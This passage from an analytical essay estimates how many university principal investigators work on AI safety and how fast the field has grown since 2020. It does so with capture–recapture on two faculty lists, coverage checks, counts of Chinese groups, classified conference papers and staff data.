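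Fame is the likeliest reason that professors on one list tend to be on the other. A well-known professor at a large American university is easy for any compiler to find, and probably hears about the membership list as well. This inflates the overlap and makes the estimate too low. If the field had 50 well-known professors with an 80% chance of being on each list, and 200 obscure ones with a 10% chance, each list would have about 60 names, with 34 on both, and Chapman's formula would give 105 instead of 250. Shared sources would also lower the estimate, and whoever compiled the supervisor list could easily have copied names from the institute's page.

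Differences in definition have the opposite effect and raise the estimate. Of the 11 people whom 80,000 Hours lists under interpretability, only Roger Grosse was on the membership list in April 2024, perhaps because the others didn't think of their work as "existential safety". The smaller overlap makes the formula give a higher number of missing people, even though some of the 11 have a good reason not to be on the membership list.

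The estimate also depends on when each list was compiled, and the supervisor list is undated. If professors only entered the field between the two dates, the estimate would be right for the later date. If some also left, it would be too high for both dates.

People who shouldn't be on the lists mostly push the estimate up, since a mistaken entry usually appears on only one list. Removing Clark and Hippke lowers the estimate by five, while removing Bowman, who is on both lists, raises it by one. A strict definition could have a much larger effect. If it excluded 6 of the 17 people found only on the membership list and 14 of the 41 found only on the supervisor list, the estimate would fall to about 72, less than the number of names at the start. It is therefore better to apply the rules to both lists before doing the capture–recapture.

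The range of 84 to 144 shows only how much the estimate would vary if lists of the same kind had happened to include different people from the same population. It covers none of these faults. It doesn't reflect disagreement about whether a professor of image robustness belongs in that population, and both 72 and 191 lie outside it. The method also misses anyone who has no chance of being on either list, such as a fairness researcher who would refuse to join one and whom no compiler would put on the other.

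Estimating separate groups can help when some people are more likely to be listed than others. Going by the institutions on the lists, the United States and Canada have 52 of the 75 people and an estimated total of about 70. Everywhere else has 23 people and an estimated total of 41. The sum, 111, is almost the same as before, but the lists seem to cover about three quarters of the people in the United States and Canada and little more than half of those elsewhere. The second figure is very rough because it depends on only four shared names.

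### Checking the coverage with other lists

A third list can show how complete the first two are. McAleese's 2025 table of safety organisations lists 13 active groups that each belong to a single professor, and 11 of those professors are among the 75. The two missing are Shi Feng at George Washington University and Yaodong Yang at Peking University.

The 85% coverage estimate comes from a sample of only 13 people, so its 95% interval is wide, from about 58% to 96%. Those 13 were also the easiest people to find, so dividing 75 by the estimate, which gives a field of about 89 people, may undercount the field.

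The 13 also provide a test of the method, because their true total is known. Nine of them are on the April 2024 membership list, ten are on the supervisor list and eight are on both. Chapman's formula gives (10 × 11 / 9) − 1, or about 11. That is two too low, as one would expect if well-known people tend to be on both lists, although a gap that small could be chance.

Grlists give a very different estimate. Public announcements identify ten Alignment Project awards, with 14 named investigators. Only two of them, Jin and Surya Ganguli, are among the 75. If the 75 include the same share of the whole field, 14%, the field has 525 people. Chapman's formula, applied to these two lists, gives about 379, but because they share only two names, the interval runs from fewer people than the lists already contain to about 700.

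Neither check is fair, because the professors in McAleese's table are mostly established safety researchers, while the Alignment Project deliberately looked for people from other fields, some of whom would not meet a minimum share of research time. The coverage rate for people who now meet a narrow definition is presumably between the two. The check is worth repeating with a list from a different source, perhaps the database of professors described in *Learn more context on large-scale risks from advanced AI*.

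### Chinese faculty

Neither list includes anyone at a Chinese university, and capture–recapture can't correct for that omission. With no Chinese-university names on either list, and so none on both, Chapman's formula estimates that there are (1 × 1 / 1) − 1 = 0 such investigators, which is wrong because there is at least one, Yang.

The best available counts of Chinese groups start from papers. Concordia AI's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) used papers on frontier models that were released between April 2023 and May 2024 and had a substantial contribution from Chinese authors. It treated the last two or three authors of each paper as the likely leaders, and counted a group if at least one member was in that position on three or more papers. Eleven groups qualified, most of them at universities.

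An earlier edition from October 2023 listed 13 groups. Concordia AI then raised its standard for inclusion, removed five groups that had too few relevant papers, and added four. It also merged two centres at Tsinghua University because Huang Minlie led the relevant work at both, which is the right decision when counting principal investigators.

EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026) reports that Concordia AI identified 28 key groups in July 2026, including 20 at universities. If each of the 20 has a different leader, China has at least 20 faculty PIs whom neither list includes, and adding them would raise the total from 75 to at least 95.

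Twenty is probably well below the real number. A single group can have several PIs, and a minimum of three papers in about a year is demanding. If the 2026 edition kept that minimum, and if groups follow the same pattern as authors, Lotka's formula suggests that lowering it to two papers would raise the count from 20 to between 33 and 49. The 2024 edition also left out safety research on smaller models, which Concordia AI thinks partly explains why it found so little interpretability work. This could exclude a professor in Shanghai who studies the internals of small language models, even if a colleague in Boston does the same research.

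Translation causes errors in the other direction. The Chinese term for AI safety, 人工智能安全, also covers AI security, such as protecting a company's models from theft. Searching university websites for the term will bring up security specialists who fit neither definition, so somebody has to read their papers. Copying the Chinese characters for each name into the merged list helps to separate people whose names look identical in Latin letters. Concordia AI, for example, gives Yang's name as "YANG Yaodong (杨耀东)", with the surname in capitals.

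Directories of safety organisations are particularly likely to miss these people. According to The Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China*, China has no equivalent of the American safety nonprofits, and universities do the corresponding work. Someone who looks for nonprofits will conclude that hardly anyone in China works on safety. The forum post *AI Safety in China*, for example, guessed that 10 to 20 people had jobs in the field there, most of them expatriates and effective altruists. The post is older than the recent counts, so growth explains some of the difference, but its guess was unlikely to include a professor at Tsinghua who had never heard of effective altruism.

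The practical remedy is to look up who leads each of the groups Concordia AI identified. The interactive website that Concordia AI announced in its newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, alongside the 2026 report would be a sensible place to start. Until someone has done this, a total built from the two lists should be labelled "outside China".

### New hires

New professors are also slow to appear on the lists. The newest membership list has 28 assistant professors. Half of them were already members in April 2024, and 10 of those 14 are on the supervisor list. Of the 14 who joined later, only Jin is on it.

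Some of the 14 may have held their posts for years before they were listed. Still, a gap of 10 to one is hard to attribute to chance, and applicants who rely on an old list will miss many of the professors most likely to have room for them.

Some new faculty may be listed in the other half of the membership page, the section for AI researchers, where Barez used to be. That section gives a university but no job title for several people, including Amir-Hossein Karimi at Waterloo. Checking all such entries would take an hour or two. The surest way to find other new hires is to check where recent doctoral graduates and postdocs from well-known safety groups now work, and to repeat this each autumn when new appointments begin.

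### Reporting the result

Merging the newest membership list with the supervisor list gives 103 people. Adding Feng and one leader from each of the 20 Chinese university groups would bring the total to 124, assuming Yang leads one of those groups. The next table shows how someone could report the results of checking all 124 people. Its numbers are invented because nobody has done this check.

| Category | Rule | People |
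|---|---|---|
| Core | Directs a group and can be the sole supervisor of a doctoral student; at least a quarter of the group's work, or at least two doctoral students, on misalignment, misuse or loss of control of highly capable AI | 55 |
| Adjacent | Passes the same test of post; enough work on safety under the broad definition, but not under the narrow one | 36 |
| Uncertain | The post or the share of safety work is unclear after a search and an email | 21 |
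| Not counted | Not a PI, has left, or does too little work on safety | 12 |
| **All names checked** | **Lists saved and posts checked in November 2026** | **124** |

This table implies a narrow total of 55, or 76 if every uncertain case belongs in the core, and a broad total between 91 and 112. These totals count named people. An estimate of how many others exist should go on a separate line, with the lists it is based on and the size of their overlap, so that nobody mistakes a statistical guess for professors an applicant could write to. The person responsible for the count should also publish the decisions on borderline cases, or at least share them on request, leaving out the names of people who wouldn't want to appear.

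Most bad counts are easy to recognise because they have no date or no written rule for whom to include. A less obvious sign is a total taken straight from the rows of a web page, including the row for sending feedback. Another is a capture–recapture estimate whose interval is presented as the full uncertainty, or whose two lists contain entries copied from each other. Checking for a few expected names also helps. If a count that claims to cover the world includes nobody in Beijing, or lists Bowman's group at New York University as active, its compiler probably merged some lists without checking the result.

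## Measuring growth since 2020

A dated, merged list shows how many professors worked on safety at one time, but measuring growth since 2020 also requires a list for that year made by the same rules, and nobody has published one. The available growth rates are for papers, staff or organisations, and they range from 17% to 107% a year. Over five years, a field growing at 17% a year slightly more than doubles, while one growing at 107% becomes about 38 times as large.

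### Six years of conference papers

Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, found the fastest growth. They studied every main-track paper with a usable abstract that ten conferences accepted from 2020 to 2025, 69,290 in all. Four of the conferences cover machine learning, three cover language processing, and three cover ethics and society.

AI safety was defined narrowly as research on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems against misalignment, misuse, loss of control and catastrophic risk. Research on harms to people and groups, such as discrimination or loss of privacy, was classed as ethics. Robustness and explanation research on narrow or deployed models was classed as reliability, and everything else as general machine learning. An attack on an image classifier therefore counts as reliability research, but an attack on a language model counts as safety research.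 Interpretability research counts as safety if it gives general insight into how models work, even if it uses a toy model.

A language model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, sorted the papers into the four classes by title and abstract. Unclear cases had to go into safety or ethics, so that few relevant papers would be lost at this stage. This step kept 8,374 papers, 3,172 of them classed as safety. A later version of the model then scored whether safety or ethics was a side note in each paper, one of two equal goals, or the main goal. Removing the papers where it was a side note left 2,182 safety papers and 4,226 ethics papers.

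The number of safety papers accepted rose from 34 in 2020 (0.5% of all accepted papers) to 1,282 in 2025 (6.4%). Most of the increase came after 2023, with the count rising from 160 that year to 580 in 2024.

To check the labels, Silva and Oduro had Gemma 4, a model from a different family, repeat both stages on samples of 400 and 454 papers. Weighted to match the whole collection, the models agreed 98% of the time on which papers to keep at the first stage. They agreed 85% of the time on whether safety or ethics was central enough. The second figure is less impressive than it looks, because the DeepSeek model passed 77% of the papers at that stage, and two models that each pass most papers will often agree by luck. Cohen's kappa (κ) corrects for this:

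κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Silva and Oduro report a κ of 0.46 for the centrality score (95% interval 0.30 to 0.61), which is moderate agreement on the usual scale. With observed agreement of 85%, chance agreement must have been about 72%, since (0.85 − 0.72) / (1 − 0.72) = 0.46. This implies that Gemma passed roughly nine papers in ten, so a count based on Gemma's scores would have been higher.

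Kappa tends to fall when one answer is much more common than the other, even if two raters seldom disagree. Gwet's AC1, which is less affected by this, was 0.79. One author also read the papers whose centrality the models rated differently, and agreed with the DeepSeek model's rating in 29 of 34 cases. This is fairly reassuring, but that author helped write the definitions, and nobody looked for papers that both models got wrong.

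### Silva and Oduro's case against the definition

Silva and Oduro used this definition deliberately, although they object to it. AI developers use it in their frontier safety frameworks, the policies that state which dangers would oblige a company to act. The frameworks focus on weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. Most set no threshold for racial harm, so they would not require a company to act if its model systematically disadvantaged Black people in housing, employment or the courts. NVIDIA's and Cohere's are exceptions.

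The objection starts from the theorist Sylvia Wynter, who argued that modern Western thought treats one kind of person, the white bourgeois man, as if he were all of humanity. What Wynter called the overrepresentation of Man makes Black and Indigenous people into the Other, and it supplied a justification for slavery and colonialism. Silva and Oduro argue that the prevailing definition of AI safety does the same thing, because it determines whose harm counts as catastrophe and whose counts as bias. In their view, anti-Blackness is catastrophic, and nobody can achieve safety without addressing it. They also follow Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres in tracing the safety movement's ideas about intelligence to eugenics.

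From Wynter's critique they derived three predictions, and stated beforehand what would count against each:

- Research on racial harm would stay out of the conferences where safety research appears.
- Safety papers would rely on measurements of models, and seldom on evidence from people or from systems in use.
- Abstracts would describe racial harm as bias and not as a safety problem.

Harm to people or social groups comes up in 11% of safety abstracts and 78% of ethics abstracts. Eight of the 2,182 safety papers mention race, and none names Black or African-diaspora communities. Of 254 papers that focus on race, three describe the harm in safety terms, but several of the others report that safety measures, such as toxicity filters and alignment training, harm speakers of African American English.

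Silva and Oduro acknowledge that some of this follows from the sorting rules, which usually put papers on social bias in language models under ethics. The finding about wording is better evidence, because the model coded each abstract's vocabulary separately from its class. It shows that researchers keep the two subjects apart, but counting abstracts can't establish why. A division of labour between specialists would produce much the same numbers as the history Silva and Oduro describe.

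They also found that control, scheming, dangerous capabilities and biological risk together account for 28 of the 2,182 safety papers, while interpretability, red-teaming and alignment training account for 72%. This is awkward for people who defend the narrow definition, because hardly any of the growth has come from papers mainly about the catastrophes that are supposed to justify it.

### Growth in number and growth in share

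Growth over several years is easiest to compare as a constant annual rate:

annual growth = (last value / first value)^(1 / number of years) − 1

For the narrow safety papers, 1,282 / 34 is 37.7, and the fifth root of 37.7 is 2.07, which means 107% a year. (There are six years of data but only five years of growth between 2020 and 2025. Taking the sixth root by mistake would give 83%.)

The conferences also grew, from 6,946 accepted papers in 2020 to 20,160 in 2025, or 24% a year. A subject that kept its share of papers would have grown at the same rate. Dividing a subject's annual growth factor by the conferences' gives the annual growth in its share. For narrow safety, this is 2.07 / 1.24 = 1.67, so its share of accepted papers grew by 67% a year.

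| Papers | 2020 | 2025 | Annual growth in number | Annual growth in share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety, narrow definition | 34 | 1,282 | 107% | 67% |
| Ethics | 318 | 1,213 | 31% | 6% |
| Safety and ethics together | 352 | 2,495 | 48% | 20% |
| All accepted papers | 6,946 | 20,160 | 24% | – |

Most of the growth in ethics came from larger conferences. The number is useful to an applicant looking for a supervisor, but the share is a better measure of whether computer science is turning towards safety. The two can move in opposite directions. Agent foundations, the theory of how goal-directed agents reason and behave, fell from 17.6% of safety papers to 0.6%. Silva and Oduro write that it almost disappeared, although the number of papers rose from six to about eight.

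The table also shows that adding ethics more than halves the growth rate, because ethics was already well established in 2020. The combined total was ten times the narrow one in 2020 but less than twice as large by 2025, so today's ratio cannot be used to convert an old broad count of professors to a narrow one. Changing definitions between two dates distorts the growth rate even more. Comparing the narrow total in 2020 with the combined total in 2025 would give 136% a year, and comparing the combined total in 2020 with the narrow one in 2025 would give 30%.

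A third option is to add the reliability class to safety, which Silva and Oduro suggest for readers who prefer a broader definition. This would probably make a large difference. Silva and Oduro matched 4,317 of their papers to papers that Roytburg and Miller had sorted using a broader safety class. Of the 1,882 matched papers that Roytburg and Miller classed as safety, Silva and Oduro's first stage put 27% in safety, 31% in reliability and 32% in general machine learning. The two studies agreed on 81% of the ethics papers.

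### How firm the 107% is

The growth rate depends heavily on the centrality score, the weakest label in the study. Silva and Oduro compared the papers that survived both stages with all those that passed the first. The first-stage share was about 1.5 to 2 percentage points higher in every year, and they concluded that the upward trend was real. That seems right, but including the dropped papers lowers the growth rate, because 1.5 points is three times the 2020 share of 0.5% but small relative to the 2025 share of 6.4%. With a gap of 1.5 points, there would be roughly 138 safety papers in 2020 and 1,584 in 2025, or growth of 63% a year. With a gap of 2 points, growth would be 58% a year.

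Which rate is better depends on what the dropped papers were. They may have been ordinary papers that the first stage wrongly flagged. If it wrongly flags a fixed proportion of ordinary papers each year, the gap will stay constant, and removing those papers gives the correct rate. The 29 decisions out of 34 in favour of the DeepSeek model support this reading. But many authors may have mentioned safety as a side benefit in 2020 and presented similar work as safety research by 2025. With a gap of 1.5 points, about a quarter of the first-stage safety papers passed the centrality test in 2020 and about four fifths in 2025. Reading the hundred or so papers dropped from 2020 would take a few days and settle most of the question.

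The 2020 base is only 34 papers. If the model had found 50, growth would have been 91% a year. The tracker of three machine-learning conferences gives a similar figure of 96% a year, from 26 papers in 2020 to 744 in 2025. This agreement adds little evidence because the tracker used a related DeepSeek model and nearly the same four classes, and its conferences are also among the ten.

### Growth under a broad definition

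ETO's classifier, which covers a much wider range of safety topics and publications, shows slower growth. ETO reported that safety research grew 312% from 2018 to 2023, which works out at 33% a year, compounded. That period ends before the 2024 jump, but this explains only part of the difference, since the narrower set of papers grew 68% a year between 2020 and 2023. The broad set also had far more papers to begin with.

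AI research as a whole also grew. According to ETO's *The state of global AI research*, it more than doubled from 2017 to 2022, which is growth of at least 15% a year. If that rate also held for 2018 to 2023, the share of AI research devoted to safety in the broad sense grew by at most about 16% a year.

Newer figures from ETO, for 2019 to 2024, show how much growth varies by country:

| Country of at least one author | Growth, 2019–2024 | Per year |
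|---|---|---|
| United States | 66% | 11% |
| United Kingdom | 119% | 17% |
| Germany | 139% | 19% |
| China | 365% | 36% |
| India | 1,481% | 74% |

Among the ten countries with the most articles, only China and India increased their output by more than 312%, the worldwide growth that ETO had reported earlier. Lists of safety professors lean heavily towards American universities, so even a careful comparison of two such lists could miss much of the growth.

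Growth in language model research probably explains part of the gap between the narrow and broad rates. ETO found that research on large language models grew 886% from 2019 to 2024, or 58% a year. A definition limited to highly capable systems will include more papers each year as researchers move to those systems, even if the proportion of researchers who care about safety stays the same.

### Staff and founding dates

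McAleese's 2025 analysis gives a growth rate of 21% a year for staff at technical safety organisations. This rate comes from a curve fitted to the years 2010 to 2025, and growth was slow for the first ten of them. The table in the analysis gives a faster rate of 31% a year since 2020, based on 154 FTEs at the 16 listed organisations that existed in 2020 and 604 at all organisations active in 2025.

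Even that is probably too low, because McAleese applied each organisation's recent staff number to every year since its founding, which inflates the early years but not the latest one. Google DeepMind, for example, started in 2010 and has 30 safety researchers in the table, so the chart shows 30 there in 2010. This method gave about 50 people in the whole field for 2015. A commenter who was around at the time would have guessed at most 30, and McAleese agreed that the estimate was too high.

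McAleese's 2022 post had assumed that an organisation starts with one person and grows steadily to its present size. Applying that assumption to the 2025 table changes the result considerably:

| Assumption about earlier staff | FTEs in 2020 | FTEs in 2025 | Annual growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recent size in every year | 154 | 604 | 31% |
| One person at the founding, then steady growth | 80 | 604 | 50% |

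Both figures for 2020 are guesses. Archived staff pages for the 16 organisations would replace them with something close to a measurement.

Missing closures have the opposite effect. The table includes only three closed organisations, and any others that existed in 2020 but closed before someone compiled the list would be missing from the 2020 total, making growth look too fast. Compilers also discover old organisations late. McAleese's estimate for 2016 rose from under 50 people in the 2022 post to over 100 in the 2025 post, partly because the list had grown. Another commenter suggested that, if this pattern continues, the present total could be too low by a factor of 1.5 to 2.

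Founding dates work better for counting PIs, because a professor's group has one PI regardless of its age. McAleese's table lists 13 active professor-led groups, six of them founded in 2020 or earlier. The total rose to eight in 2021, 12 in 2022 and 13 in 2024, an average growth of about 17% a year from 2020 to 2025.

With so few groups, one mistake changes the growth rate noticeably. If one of the six started after 2020, the rate would be 21%. If the list omits one group that existed in 2020 and has since closed, the rate would be 13%. The start dates are also imprecise. The table dates the Tegmark group to 2022, but Max Tegmark was a professor at MIT long before then, so that row records a change of research subject, not a new post.

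The groups' start dates are also suspicious, because only one of the 13, Shi Feng's, dates from after 2022. Including Samuel Bowman's group, which ran from 2022 to 2024, there were 13 professor-led groups in both 2022 and 2025. Over the last two of those years, narrow safety papers rose eightfold. It is much more likely that the compiler hadn't yet noticed the newer professors than that universities stopped producing them. The faculty section of the Future of Life Institute's community page has grown by about 27% a year since April 2024, if the newest copy dates from late 2026, but that rate includes almost no departures.

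### Why papers can grow faster than PIs

The rates so far, from fastest to slowest, are:

| What grew | Period | Annual growth |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow safety papers at ten conferences | 2020–2025 | 107% |
| Safety and ethics papers at the same conferences | 2020–2025 | 48% |
| Broad safety articles worldwide | 2018–2023 | 33% |
| Technical safety staff, assuming recent size in every year | 2020–2025 | 31% |
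| Technical safety staff, fitted curve | 2010–2025 | 21% |
| Professor-led groups in McAleese's table | 2020–2025 | 17% |

Ignoring papers from companies and papers that two PIs share, the number of papers equals the number of PIs times the average number of papers per PI. If the number of PIs had grown by 17% a year while the number of narrow papers grew by 107% a year, the average PI would have published 17 times as many safety papers in 2025 as in 2020. No professor's group becomes that productive in five years, so either the table omits most of the PIs behind the papers, or much existing research moved into the safety category, or probably both.

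Some of the increase in papers per PI is real. An assistant professor hired in 2020 might have had one student that year and six by 2025, and the group could easily publish six times as much with no change in the number of PIs. Larger conferences also leave room for each group to publish more. Because new groups take time to grow, papers lag behind hiring, and a burst of appointments in 2025 would hardly show up in conference proceedings until 2027 or later.

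Established professors who switch to safety research can add papers much faster than new hires can. One with ten students who moves from image recognition to jailbreaks may publish several safety papers within a year. The conference tracker's data are consistent with this. In 2019, five of its nine safety papers had links to a known safety organisation or funder, compared with about one in six in 2026. Nine papers are too few for a precise comparison, but most of the later growth clearly came from outside the organisations that compilers watch.

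Relabelling increases the number of papers counted as safety research without any change in the research itself. A professor who has studied the same robustness problem for ten years may start calling it safety because reviewers or funders now like the word. The number of Google Scholar profiles tagged "AI governance" grew by at least 88% a year from 2022 to 2025, while McAleese estimated that the staff of non-technical safety organisations grew by about 30% a year. The periods and populations differ, but the figures suggest that the use of a label can grow much faster than the number of jobs.

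A fixed minimum number of papers can also make the number of PIs appear to grow. For its 2024 report, Concordia AI found that Chinese researchers had released nearly 15 papers a month on frontier safety over the previous six months, up from six a month over the seven months before that. Its list of key groups still shrank to 11 because the report used a stricter minimum of three papers. By April 2026 researchers were releasing 57 papers a month, and Concordia AI listed 28 key groups that July, according to EconoTimes. Monthly papers had nearly quadrupled, while the number of key groups had grown to two and a half times its earlier level. If Concordia AI kept the three-paper minimum, some of the 17 extra groups may have already existed but published only one or two papers a year.

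Counting authors instead of papers also doesn't show whether the number of principal investigators has grown. Most authors in Roytburg and Miller's data have a single paper and are presumably students or occasional collaborators, so the number of authors can rise because existing professors have larger teams.

### Following a fixed panel of departments

A better design is to choose a set of university departments, list their professors in 2020, and follow all of them, whether or not they ever publish on safety. Because the list doesn't depend on who later became known for safety work, researchers can use it to separate three groups that ordinary counts mix together: new hires, people who were already professors in 2020 and have since changed topic, and professors whose work stayed the same while its label changed.

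1. Choose the departments without looking at their safety research. Include some in China and India, and some in law and philosophy.
2. Reconstruct each department's faculty list for autumn 2020 from archived web pages, and make another for autumn 2025.
3. Trace everyone on the 2020 list to their current job, so that a professor who moves to another university doesn't look like a departure. For the same reason, count people as new hires only if their first post as a PI began after 2020.
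4. Collect each professor's papers from 2018 to 2020 and from 2023 to 2025, and apply one written definition to both periods.
5. Give one reader the methods and results without the title, abstract or introduction, and ask whether the work meets the definition. Ask another reader whether the title, abstract and introduction present it as safety research.

The last step identifies relabelling. If a professor's methods and results met the definition in both periods but only the recent papers mention safety, only the label has changed. If only the recent methods and results meet the definition, the professor is a convert. Neither reader should know when a paper appeared, though anyone in the field can roughly date a paper by the model it uses.

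Measuring growth requires a rule, set in advance, for counting researchers whose earlier work was close to AI safety. For example, a professor who studied attacks on image classifiers in 2019 and now studies attacks on language models may be using much the same mathematics. She counts as new to the field under a narrow definition, because the system and the possible harm have changed, but as already part of it under a broad one.

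Suppose the panel had 2,000 professors in 2020, and the readers reached the following invented results:

| Professors who count as safety PIs by label | 2020 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Counted in both years | 24 | 24 |
| Retired, moved to a company or changed topic | 6 | 0 |
| Same work in both years, new label | 0 | 12 |
| Converts | 0 | 21 |
| New hires | 0 | 18 |
| Total | 30 | 75 |

Counting by label, the number grew from 30 to 75, or 20% a year. But the 12 relabelled professors were already doing qualifying work in 2020 and should be counted in both years. Including them in the 2020 count gives growth from 42 to 75, or 12% a year. The distinction between new hires, converts and relabelled professors also matters to funders. New hires show that universities are creating or filling posts, while converts suggest that grants and students can draw existing faculty into the field. Funding relabelled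 work may add no new research.

The panel's main weakness is its sample size. If about 1.5% of professors work on safety, a random panel of 2,000 contains 30 of them, give or take 11, which is too few for a precise growth rate. Including every department that had a known safety group in 2020, adding a random sample of the others, and weighting the results for the different sampling rates would help. The panel also misses universities and institutes that opened after 2020, so their PIs need a separate count.

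Someone with only a week could look up when each of the 64 faculty on the Future of Life Institute's page first became a PI, and read two or three of their papers from around 2020. This would show how the current faculty entered the field, but it wouldn't measure growth, because everyone who has left since then is missing. About half of those with an ordinary professor's title are assistant professors, and since universities usually decide on tenure after about six years, most of them probably started after 2020. The papers would show how many of the others were working on safety before then.
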